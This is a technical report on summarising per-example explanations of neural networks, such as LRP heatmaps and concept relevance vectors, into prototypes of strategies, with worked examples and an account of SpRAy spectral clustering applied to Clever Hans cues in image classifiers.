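# Summarising per-example explanations into prototypes of a neural network's strategies

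## Why explanations of single predictions need summarising

A prototype summary of a neural network is a small set of representative cases, each showing one way the network arrives at its outputs. Researchers make one by explaining thousands of individual predictions, grouping similar explanations and keeping one representative per group. The technique belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning research that studies why models give the outputs they do. Most of the technique's founding results date from before 2025 and concern image classifiers that are small by 2026 standards. Work on language models came later.

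### Explaining one prediction

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "ship" or "horse". It computes these scores through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the units below it by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The most common such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a large collection of labelled pictures. Anyone with the trained weights can compute the scores for a new picture, but there are often millions of weights, and people can't tell from reading them why the picture got those scores.

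A linear model's predictions are easy to explain because each feature has one weight that applies to every input. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates how a non-linear model differs, using measurements of iris flowers. The paper's linear classifier separates the species by sepal width for every flower, while its non-linear classifier uses a mixture of sepal width and sepal length that varies from flower to flower. What the non-linear model relies on therefore has to be described separately for each input. A per-example explanation, also called a local explanation, describes what a model relied on for one input and one output. An attribution is a per-example explanation made up of scores, one for each input feature or internal part, and each score is the relevance of that feature or part. A heatmap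 is an attribution over the pixels of an image, drawn as a picture.

Much of the work on prototypes uses an attribution method with the name layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it as a way of dividing a classifier's output score among the pixels. The division starts at the output and works down. Each unit shares out its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed, and the process repeats until it reaches the input. If unit $i$ has output $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$ above it, its contribution to $j$ is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and its relevance is

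$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the units that feed $j$.

A network with three inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output illustrates the rule. The inputs are 1, 2 and 1. Hidden unit A has weights 2, 1 and 0, so its sum is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. Hidden unit B has weights 0, 2 and −1, so its sum is 0 + 4 − 1 = 3. The output unit gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 2, so the score is 4 + 6 = 10. Working backwards from the score, the rule assigns a relevance of 4 to A and 6 to B. A's relevance splits evenly between the first two inputs. B's splits in the ratio 4 to −1 between the second and third inputs, so the second gets 6 × 4/3 = 8 from B and the third gets 6 × (−1/3) = −2.

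| Input (value) | Relevance through A | Relevance through B | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 (2) | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 (1) | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The scores in each layer add up to the output score of 10, with 4 + 6 in the middle layer and 2 + 10 − 2 at the bottom. Bach and colleagues call this a conservation law. Input 3 has a negative score because it lowered the output.

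Conservation alone does not determine the scores, though. Someone could divide B's relevance by absolute size, giving four fifths to input 2 and one fifth to input 3. The total would still be correct, but input 3 would count in favour of an output that it had reduced. Bach and colleagues use a case of this kind to show that LRP is a set of constraints with many solutions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) likewise treats it as a family of rules and holds that researchers should justify their choice for each layer. One preset in Zennit, the attribution library described in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021), applies three different rules to different layers. Two people can therefore get different heatmaps from the same network and picture, and any grouping of heatmaps depends on which rules were chosen.

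In practice the sum is also only approximate. Most units add a constant, the bias, to their sum, and under the basic rule the bias takes a share of the relevance, which never reaches the pixels. With a bias of 1, unit B's total would have been 4, and a quarter of its relevance would have been lost. A small stabilising constant, which prevents enormous scores when the denominator is close to zero, absorbs a little more.

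A simpler attribution method, Input×Gradient, multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input, and in the example it gives the same 2, 10 and −2. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) showed that the basic LRP rule is equivalent to Input×Gradient in networks of piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs, provided the denominators include the bias terms. According to *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a modified form of Input×Gradient gives LRP scores for a language model's inputs and hidden states in a single backward pass.

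### From pixels to concepts

A heatmap marks the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, whose heatmap is brightest on the head, around a black eye and a red stripe. The heatmap does not show whether colour or shape mattered there, or how much the plumage counted by comparison.

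LRP already provides some of the missing information, because its backward pass assigns a relevance to every unit it crosses, as it gave 4 to A and 6 to B. In an image network, the units of a hidden layer are usually grouped into channels, and each channel detects one pattern across the whole image. Researchers call this pattern a concept. If a channel responds to fur, the sum of its units' relevances measures how much fur contributed to the score for "dog". A concept relevance vector lists these sums, one per concept, and several of the later methods group these vectors instead of heatmaps.

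Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, also shows where in the input each concept is. It repeats the backward pass with all but the chosen channels masked out. Masking A in the small network leaves the column for B, (0, 8, −2), as a heatmap for whatever B detects; the ordinary heatmap is the sum of the two columns. To learn what a channel detects, the researchers collect the pictures in which it received the most relevance. Earlier work collected the pictures that activated it most strongly, but they found that a strongly active channel may contribute little to the prediction. For the flicker, the most relevant feature was a dotted texture, which a heatmap centred on the head would not have revealed.

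Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help people. They trained two classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image, and asked participants to judge from explanations whether the border had affected a prediction. Participants who saw CRP explanations spotted the influence in 89.1% of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the cases where it did not. For Integrated Gradients, a pixel attribution method, the figures were 53.7% and 49.7%, which is close to guessing, but participants who saw its heatmaps reported the highest confidence of any group. Because all participants knew about the border beforehand, the study supports using concept explanations to confirm a suspected cue but did not test whether they help people discover an unsuspected one.

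People still have to judge what a channel detects, and one channel can serve several purposes. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Achtibat and colleagues found a channel that responds to the thin white lettering of watermarks on pictures of safes, mops and can openers. The same channel helps the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web.

### Too many to read, too different to average

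Explaining a network's predictions on a dataset produces at least one explanation per input. PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image dataset of its time, has 9,963 pictures. A person who spent half a minute on one heatmap per picture would need 83 hours to view them all. Concept explanations take longer to read, because a single prediction can involve hundreds of concepts.

Careful manual inspection can also miss a network's strategies. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps by hand for all twenty PASCAL VOC categories and missed that their network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders. Preprocessing had added the padding to make the images square, and for aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. The researchers noticed this strategy only after a program had grouped the heatmaps. Rare behaviour is even easier to miss in a random sample. If a cue drives one prediction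 in a hundred, fifty randomly chosen heatmaps will include no example of it about 60% of the time. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, add that even when a model uses such a cue consistently, an individual explanation may not reveal it.

Averaging all the explanations for a category can hide the different features a network relies on. In Lapuschkin and colleagues' study, the relevance lies on the sails for some ships and on the bow or the wheelhouse for others. The average of these heatmaps is a patch in the centre of the picture, which is useless as an explanation because it mostly reflects where ships tend to sit in photographs.

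The same problem arises outside image data. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider a model that computes $a_1X_1 + a_2X_2$ when a sixth feature is negative and $a_3X_3 + a_4X_4$ when it is positive. If both cases are equally common, averaging over the whole dataset credits all four features, although each prediction uses at most two of them. They instead measure, for every example, how much prediction quality drops when each feature is unavailable, cluster the examples by those numbers, and average only within clusters. They also proved that local Shapley values, a popular attribution method from game theory, can give $X_3$ and $X_4$ non-zero scores for an input on which the model uses only $X_1$ and $X_2$. Such scores mix the two regimes before any averaging, so grouping the examples afterwards cannot be relied on to separate them.

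### Strategies, Clever Hans and prototypes

A summary therefore needs to preserve the division into cases. A strategy is the set of features or internal parts that a model relies on for a group of predictions. For example, a model may rely on sails to classify some ships and on the bow to classify others. The term does not imply that the network plans. Researchers infer strategies from clusters of similar explanations, which are evidence of a strategy but not proof.

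The strategies that researchers most want to find are Clever Hans strategies, which give right answers by using a cue that only happens to accompany those answers in the data. Such a cue is called a confounder. The name comes from a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission of experts apparently endorsed the performance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation by having people ask questions to which they did not know the answer. Hans then failed, because he had been responding to slight changes in the questioner's posture. The best-known machine example is a classifier that recognised horse pictures by a photographer's tag in the corner.

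Ordinary testing tends to miss such strategies. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that test pictures often come from the same source as the training pictures and carry the same confounders, so accuracy stays high until the model is given data from elsewhere. They cite a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays, which correlated with how common the disease was at each hospital. Whether a strategy is legitimate can depend on the purpose. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a network that scored beyond human level on the Atari game Pinball by nudging the virtual table and ignoring the flippers. This is a sensible way to collect points in the software but would fail on a physical machine.

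A prototype represents a group of similar explanations, and is either the group's average or one real example near its middle. Three prototypes would give a usable account of the ships, which the single average did not. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, 2023) use the word in this sense, for a prediction that represents a whole strategy.

The word "prototype" has another meaning in the literature on networks that are interpretable by design. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network built to identify bird species. During training, it learns ten prototypical image parts per class. It then compares every patch of a new picture with these parts and computes the class scores from the similarities. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity was 3.954 to a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 to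 a Brewer's sparrow's head. A ProtoPNet prototype is thus a piece of a training picture that the network uses to compute its prediction. In the rest of this report, prototypes describe an already trained network without changing it.

Prototypes built into a network certainly influence its output, but they require a special architecture, and people can misread them. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) shows a patch from a spotted catbird that a viewer might take to stand for the colour green, whereas the network matched it to other patches by texture, contrast and shape. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on such networks and finds that they have not become a competitive alternative to explaining a network after training, mainly because of the number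 and quality of the prototypes they learn. Prototypes found after training work with existing networks, but their connection to what the network computes is a hypothesis that needs separate evidence.

Finding prototypes takes five steps. Researchers explain many predictions with one attribution method, convert the explanations into a form with measurable distances, and group those that are close together. They then take each group's average, or a real example from it, as its prototype. Finally, they test the prototypes, for instance by removing the features that one highlights and checking whether the network's output changes.

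## Turning explanations into vectors that can be compared

A program can group explanations only if it can measure how far apart any two of them are. Researchers usually turn each explanation into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers in which a given entry means the same thing for every input. The simplest measure is then the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between matching entries. Raw explanations rarely come in this form, because a heatmap has one entry per pixel and the pictures in a dataset often differ in size. Relevance scores also add up to roughly the output score, so a confident prediction gets larger numbers than a less confident one, even if the network relied on the same features for both.

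Every way of turning an explanation into a vector discards information that a clustering algorithm can't recover. If two strategies produce the same vector, they end up in the same group. Differences unrelated to strategy, such as where an object stands in the photograph, can also split one strategy into several groups. The choice of vector therefore limits which strategies clustering can find.

### Heatmaps on a coarse grid

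Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a 20×20 grid over each heatmap and added up the relevance inside each cell. This turns each heatmap, whatever its size, into a list of 400 numbers. In a picture 500 pixels wide, a cell is 25 pixels wide, so a cue that shifts by a few pixels usually stays in the same cell. Grids of 5×5, 10×10 and 50×50 gave similar results, which suggests that cell size mattered little for the cues in their data.

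The grid does not help when a cue moves further than that. The table below shows four invented heatmaps for "horse", each with a total relevance of 10 on a four-cell grid. In the first three, the network relies mostly on a photographer's tag, and in the fourth it relies on the horse.

| Picture | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: tag at bottom left | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
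| 2: tag at bottom left | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 3: tag at top right | 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 4: no tag | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Pictures 1 and 2 are 1.4 apart, so they would fall in the same cluster. Pictures 1 and 3 are 10.7 apart, although the network relied on the same tag in both. Both are closer to picture 4 (7.1 and 6.9) than to each other. If the tag appeared somewhere different in every picture, few of the heatmaps that highlight it would be close to one another, and those heatmaps might never form a cluster.

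Something similar happened on a small scale with the real horse pictures. The tag produced two clusters, one of portrait pictures and one of landscape pictures, probably because it covers different cells in a tall picture and a wide one. Anyone looking at the two clusters can see that they show the same strategy, but nobody can notice a cue this way if it is too scattered to form a cluster. The tag sits in a corner, and the padding the network used to recognise aeroplanes always lies along the borders, so neither discovery shows that the method can find a cue that moves around.

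Adding up relevance within a cell also lets opposite scores cancel, which is more likely in larger cells. A cell with +5 on one object and −5 on the object next to it totals 0, the same as a patch of background that the network ignored.

### One number per concept

Concept relevance vectors avoid the problem of position by having one entry per channel of a hidden layer. Dreyer and colleagues use them in Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), their method for finding prototypes and comparing new predictions with them. The calculation starts with a layer and an output score $y$. At every position $p$ in the picture, channel $c$ has an activation $a_{c,p}$, which is the output of its unit there, and the network has a gradient at that unit, which is the slope of $y$ with respect to that activation. Multiplying the two and adding up the products over all positions gives the channel's relevance:

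$$\nu_c = \sum_p a_{c,p}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{c,p}}$$

This is Input×Gradient applied to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. LRP rules other than the basic one give different values of $\nu_c$. In VGG-16, an image classifier that Dreyer and colleagues studied, the last convolutional layer has 512 channels with 14×14 positions each, so the sum reduces 100,352 products to 512 numbers.

The next step divides each entry by the sum of the absolute values of all the entries:

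$$\hat\nu_c = \frac{\nu_c}{\sum_{c'} |\nu_{c'}|}$$

Dividing each relevance by the sum of the absolute values turns relevances of 12, 6 and −2 into (0.6, 0.3, −0.1). A weaker prediction with relevances of 3, 1.5 and −0.5 gives the same vector, as intended. Dividing by the plain sum would also remove the scale, but it gives extreme values when evidence for and against an output nearly cancels. Relevances of 10 and −9 add up to 1, so dividing by their sum would leave them unchanged, far from the other predictions. Their absolute values add up to 19, which gives 0.53 and −0.47. Both methods keep the signs in this example.

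In the horse example, suppose that one channel responds to the lettering of the tag and another to horses. Pictures 1, 2 and 3 all get the vector (0.8, 0.2), wherever the tag is, and picture 4 gets (0, 1), so the tag pictures now form one group. Using concept vectors, Dreyer and colleagues found correlated cues such as tennis balls in pictures of dogs and fences in front of lynxes, which have no fixed place in a photograph.

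Summing over positions can hide a strategy defined by place. If the same channels respond to the blue padding around the aeroplanes and to blue sky, the sums may look the same whether the network relied on the border or on the sky. Arrangement is lost too, because a wheel above a car and a wheel below it add the same amount to the "wheel" entry. Concept Relevance Propagation can still show where each concept was in a given picture after the grouping, but the grouping itself does not use that information. The division also removes the strength of the prediction, so weak and strong predictions can share a group.

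### Why relevance rather than activation

A simpler vector would hold only the activations, summed over the image for each channel. These include everything the layer detected, whether or not it affected the output. Relevance multiplies each activation by its effect on the output, so a channel with no effect gets a zero.

Two photographs show cats, one of them on a sofa, and a layer has channels for fur, whiskers and cushions. The activations are (5, 4, 6) for the cat on the sofa and (5, 4, 0) for the other. If the slopes of the "cat" score are 1, 2 and 0, the relevances (activation times slope) are (5, 8, 0) for both. Grouping by activation would put the pictures 6 apart and could produce a cluster of cats on sofas, even though the sofa doesn't affect the "cat" score. If the slope for cushions were 1, the sofa would be a cue for "cat", and the relevance vectors would be 6 apart too. Activations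 are also the same whichever output a researcher wants to explain, whereas a photograph of a cat and a dog has one relevance vector for "cat" and another for "dog".

Dreyer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-dimensional map of pictures from eight ImageNet classes of cats and other felines. The classes form more clearly separated groups when the map is based on relevance than when it is based on activation. But some of that separation is built in, because the relevance vector of a tiger picture contains the slopes of the "tiger" score. The map therefore gives little evidence of how well relevance separates strategies within one class, which is what a search for prototypes needs. They also measured the advantage of relevance over activation with tests of faithfulness, stability and other properties.

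How much relevance adds to activation within a class depends on the layers above the chosen one. ResNet-18, another classifier in their study, averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over the picture and multiplies the average by one fixed weight per class. The slopes for "tiger" are the same for every picture, so relevance is activation with each channel rescaled by a constant. This usefully shrinks the channels that matter little for the class, but two pictures with equal average activations always get equal relevances. VGG-16 has further ReLU layers above its last convolutional layer, so the slopes can change from picture to picture, and relevance can separate predictions that activation would not.

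### Comparing rankings

For tabular data, with features such as income or age, researchers can compare how explanations rank the features instead of comparing the raw scores. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) introduced Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), which does this. GAM takes the absolute value of each score, divides it by the total to get that feature's share of the importance, and ranks the features by share. The paper limits the method to features with a clear meaning, which a single pixel does not have.

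Let $\sigma(i)$ and $\pi(i)$ be the ranks of feature $i$ in two explanations, and let $w_i$ be the product of its two shares. The weighted Kendall distance goes through every pair of features and adds a penalty if the two explanations order that pair differently:

$$d_K = \sum_{(i,j)\in D} w_i w_j$$

Here $D$ is the set of feature pairs that the two explanations put in opposite orders. The weighted Spearman distance squares the difference between a feature's ranks:

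$$d_S = \sum_i w_i\,(\pi(i)-\sigma(i))^2$$

Suppose a model scores loan applications, and two explanations give these shares:

| Feature | Share in first (rank) | Share in second (rank) | Weight $w_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 (1) | 0.2 (3) | 0.12 |
| Debt | 0.3 (2) | 0.5 (1) | 0.15 |
| Age | 0.1 (3) | 0.3 (2) | 0.03 |

Income comes before debt in the first explanation and after it in the second, which adds 0.12 × 0.15 = 0.018 to the Kendall distance. The order of income and age also flips, adding 0.12 × 0.03 = 0.0036. Debt comes before age in both, so the Kendall distance is 0.0216. The Spearman distance is 0.12 × 4 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.66. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend Spearman for large datasets because it is faster to compute and makes differences between explanations more pronounced. They consider Kendall better behaved statistically, which favours it when speed is less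 important.

Both distances are zero whenever the order is the same. Shares of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 therefore have a distance of zero from 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, although the first prediction relies mostly on one feature and the second draws on all three almost equally. The weights can also make very different explanations look similar. With two features, shares of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) have a Kendall distance of 0.058, but shares of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) have a distance of only 0.0001, even though these two predictions rely almost entirely on different features. This happens because the formula multiplies a feature's two shares, so a feature that is decisive in one explanation and negligible in the other gets a tiny weight.

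Ibrahim and colleagues call the Kendall distance a proper metric, but it isn't one when the weights change from pair to pair. In a metric, the distance between two points is never more than the sum of their distances to a third point. Here the distance from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.99, 0.01) is zero and the distance from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.4, 0.6) is about 0.002, yet the distance from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6) is 0.058. Clustering by medoids still runs on such distances, but they are a poor guide to how much two strategies differ.

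Taking absolute values also discards whether a feature raised or lowered the output. If income raises one applicant's approval score by 6 and lowers another's by 6, GAM treats the two effects as equal. Ibrahim and colleagues chose this deliberately to measure only importance, and it does no harm if the question is which features the model uses. It is a poor fit for finding Clever Hans strategies, because a cue that raises the score would look the same as one that lowers it.

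### Which layer and which output

A concept vector also depends on the layer it comes from. Early layers of an image network tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to textures and parts of objects. In an early layer, two strategies that combine the same edges into different objects may look alike. In a late layer, the network may already have merged two cues into one pattern that its channels can't separate. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer for their VGG-16 comparisons, a layer suited to questions about objects and surroundings. Finding strategies that exist only at another level of detail would require analysing another layer.

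Researchers also have to decide which output to explain. For a horse picture that the network labels "cow", they can explain the "cow" score, which shows what led to the mistake, or the "horse" score, which shows what supported the right answer. Mixing the two in one analysis would produce clusters that reflect the choice of output as much as the network's behaviour.

Evidence shared by several classes can hide what distinguishes them. Dreyer and colleagues compared prototypes for two birds, the brambling and the robin, by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors align in direction, regardless of their length. The similarity was 80%, partly because the network uses orange-brown plumage for both. One difference was a spotted grey and white texture for the brambling. Explaining the brambling score minus the robin score would cancel whatever supports both equally, which helps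 show why the network chose one bird over the other. It would also hide a confounder that raises both scores.

### Does one neuron stand for one concept?

Calling each entry of the vector a concept assumes that a channel responds to one thing, an assumption Dreyer and colleagues made for simplicity. Their general definition allows a concept to be any direction in the layer, meaning any weighted combination of its neurons, so concepts need not match individual neurons. Using the neurons themselves reproduces the activations exactly, whereas some methods that compute new directions only approximate them.

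The choice of axes changes the distances between relevance vectors. If two channels have activations of 3 and 1 and slopes of 1 each, their relevances are 3 and 1. We can describe the same layer with two new axes, one for the sum of the channels and one for their difference. The output depends only on the sum, so the first axis gets a relevance of 4 and the second gets 0, for the same network and picture. Rotating the axes in this way doesn't change the Euclidean distances between activation vectors, so the assumption affects grouping by relevance but not grouping by activation.

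Strategies that use unrelated patterns can merge if one channel responds to both patterns, as with the channel that responds to watermark lettering and to a puma's whiskers. A pattern counts for less in the Euclidean distance if several channels respond to it. A relevance of 6 on one channel contributes 6 to the distance from a picture without the pattern, while the same relevance spread evenly over three channels contributes about 3.5.

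For several years, many researchers thought mixed neurons were typical. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neuron. Researchers therefore often trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activations into cleaner features before studying them.

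In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this evidence had been misread. Its author, Cammarata, works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped establish the earlier view. The essay estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative range of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. According to the essay, the cat and car neuron detects a V shape, which both objects have. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes its finding that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each of which detects one pose across different kinds of object. An entry like that in a concept vector has a single meaning, but a person who labels it by its most common object would get it wrong.

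Three other studies concern language models only. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the model's output, whereas most earlier work examined what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, but an automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. This supports the case for relevance, since the neuron's effect is easier to describe than its activation. In about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer, a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once. However, an entry in a concept vector needs to mean the same thing in different inputs. A channel that contributes lettering in one picture and whiskers in another would mislead even if it never contributed both at once.

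Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, traced what drives each neuron of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in different texts and how later neurons use its output. Most neurons had one role that accounted for all or nearly all of their effect, though some had mixed roles. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's activity can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features, which weakens one reason for replacing neurons with those features.

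According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay uses too loose a definition of a neuron with a single meaning and that several of its examples still look mixed. The comparison with earlier work is also uneven, because Cammarata's 2023 project judged only 1.7% of neurons readable in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Cammarata's new estimate for that model is about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

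The language-model figures don't transfer directly to image classifiers, which are far smaller. Many image classifiers also use ReLU units, which have no negative range, so counting poles separately makes no difference. Cammarata found that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones have coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network has several for particular kinds. Concept vectors from a small network may therefore be unable to separate strategies that depend on finer distinctions.

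By this account, the assumption is safest in recent architectures and weakest in the late layers of old ones. Dreyer and colleagues computed their vectors in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which dates from the same year as InceptionV1 and lacks many later improvements. A fault in one architecture may not occur in another, so the channels that dominate a VGG-16 prototype should be checked individually. One way is to collect each channel's most relevant pictures separately for every cluster and see whether they show the same pattern across clusters.

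## Grouping heatmaps by spectral clustering

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, grouped the aeroplane heatmaps. It takes the heatmaps for all the pictures in one category, adds up the relevance in each cell of the 20×20 grid, and groups the resulting vectors by spectral clustering, a general-purpose technique that links similar items into a graph and divides the graph where it has few links. A person then looks at some heatmaps from each group and decides what strategy they show, so the researchers call the method semi-automated.

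### From heatmaps to a graph

Each heatmap becomes a point in the graph. SpRAy measures the distance between every two vectors and links each heatmap to the $k$ heatmaps nearest to it:

$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } i \text{, or } i \text{ among those of } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Lapuschkin and colleagues set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of heatmaps, which gives about 6 neighbours for 300 heatmaps. They also tried weighting each link based on distance, which hardly changed the results.

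The graph records which heatmaps are close to each other, but not how far apart the distant ones are. A group can therefore have any shape, as long as chains of close neighbours connect its members. The k-means algorithm, by contrast, assigns each item to the nearest of several centres, so it tends to cut a long, thin group into pieces.

The choice of $k$ limits how small a group can be. Suppose a cue drives only three heatmaps and $k$ is 6. Each of the three has at most two neighbours that share its cue, so it must link to at least four heatmaps that don't. A strategy that rare can't become a separate part of the graph, however distinctive its heatmaps are.

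### Reading the number of groups from the eigenvalues

An example with six heatmaps shows how groups appear in the graph. Heatmaps 1, 2 and 3 are close together, and so are 4, 5 and 6. With $k = 2$, each trio forms a triangle, and one more link joins 3 and 4 because 4 is among the two nearest neighbours of 3.

The graph Laplacian is a matrix that describes these links. If $W$ is the table of all the $w_{ij}$, and $D$ is a table with each point's number of links on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the Laplacian is

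$$L = D - W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 3 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 3 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Give each heatmap $i$ a number $x_i$. The Laplacian measures how much these numbers change along the links:

$$x^\top L x = \sum_{\text{links } (i,j)} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

An eigenvector of $L$ is a list of numbers that multiplication by $L$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For an eigenvector of length 1, the eigenvalue equals the sum above, so a small eigenvalue means that the numbers barely change along any link. If every heatmap has the same number, nothing changes along any link, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. If the graph has two unconnected parts, each part can have its own number without any change along a link, so a second eigenvalue is also 0. In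 general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate parts.

The two triangles are nearly separate, so the second eigenvalue should be small. Because the graph is symmetric, its eigenvector has the form $(1, 1, b, -b, -1, -1)$. The first row of $L$ gives $\lambda = 1 - b$ and the third gives $\lambda b = 4b - 2$. Combining them yields $\lambda^2 - 5\lambda + 2 = 0$, with solutions 0.44 and 4.56. The other four eigenvalues are 0, 3, 3 and 3. Further links between the triangles change the list as follows:

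| Links between the triangles | Eigenvalues | First large gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | after the second |
| One (3–4) | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | after the second |
| Two (3–4, 2–5) | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 | after the second |
| Three (3–4, 2–5, 1–6) | 0, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5 | after the first |

An eigengap is a jump between successive eigenvalues, and its position suggests how many groups there are. With one or two links between the triangles, the gap comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two groups. With three links, each heatmap is linked to the other triangle, and the gap comes after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single group.

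Real heatmaps rarely form completely separate groups, so researchers look for eigenvalues close to 0 followed by a gap. Lapuschkin and colleagues show the limits of this method with simulated data from four bell-shaped clouds whose centres are 2 apart. When the clouds have a standard deviation of 0.2, four eigenvalues are exactly 0. At 0.4 there is still a clear gap after the fourth eigenvalue, but at 0.8 the clouds overlap so much that no clear gap remains.

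Their own analysis used a normalised Laplacian, which divides each entry by the square root of the product of the two points' link counts. This makes categories with different numbers of pictures comparable. For the two triangles joined by one link, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63, so the gap still comes after the second eigenvalue.

The eigenvectors also supply the cluster labels. Each heatmap's entries in the first few eigenvectors become its coordinates, and a simple algorithm such as k-means groups the heatmaps by these. In the example, $b$ is 0.56, so the second eigenvector is (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1). Its signs separate the two triangles, and the two heatmaps joined by the cross-link have the entries closest to zero. Automatic clustering can be unreliable, and Delzer and Bender almost never got usable labels from it and had to draw the groups by hand.

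An optional last step is to draw a map with t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar items near each other on a plane. The map helps people look through the groups but is not used to find them.

### The horses

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test pictures. The first was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that measures small edge patterns across a picture, summarises their distribution in a long vector and passes this to a linear classifier. The second was a neural network trained on ImageNet and then adapted to the PASCAL categories. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. Averaged over all categories, it was 72% for the network and 60% for the Fisher-vector classifier. For horses, however, it was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher-vector classifier,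 so the scores gave no reason to suspect that the two recognised horses differently.

For the Fisher-vector classifier, the eigenvalues showed gaps after the third and the fourth, and the researchers identified four strategies. The relevance lay on the horse and rider in one cluster, and on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping in another. In the remaining two, it lay on the photographer's tag, with the portrait version in one and the landscape version in the other. The tag appears on about a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and the test data, which explains how a classifier that relied on it could score so well.

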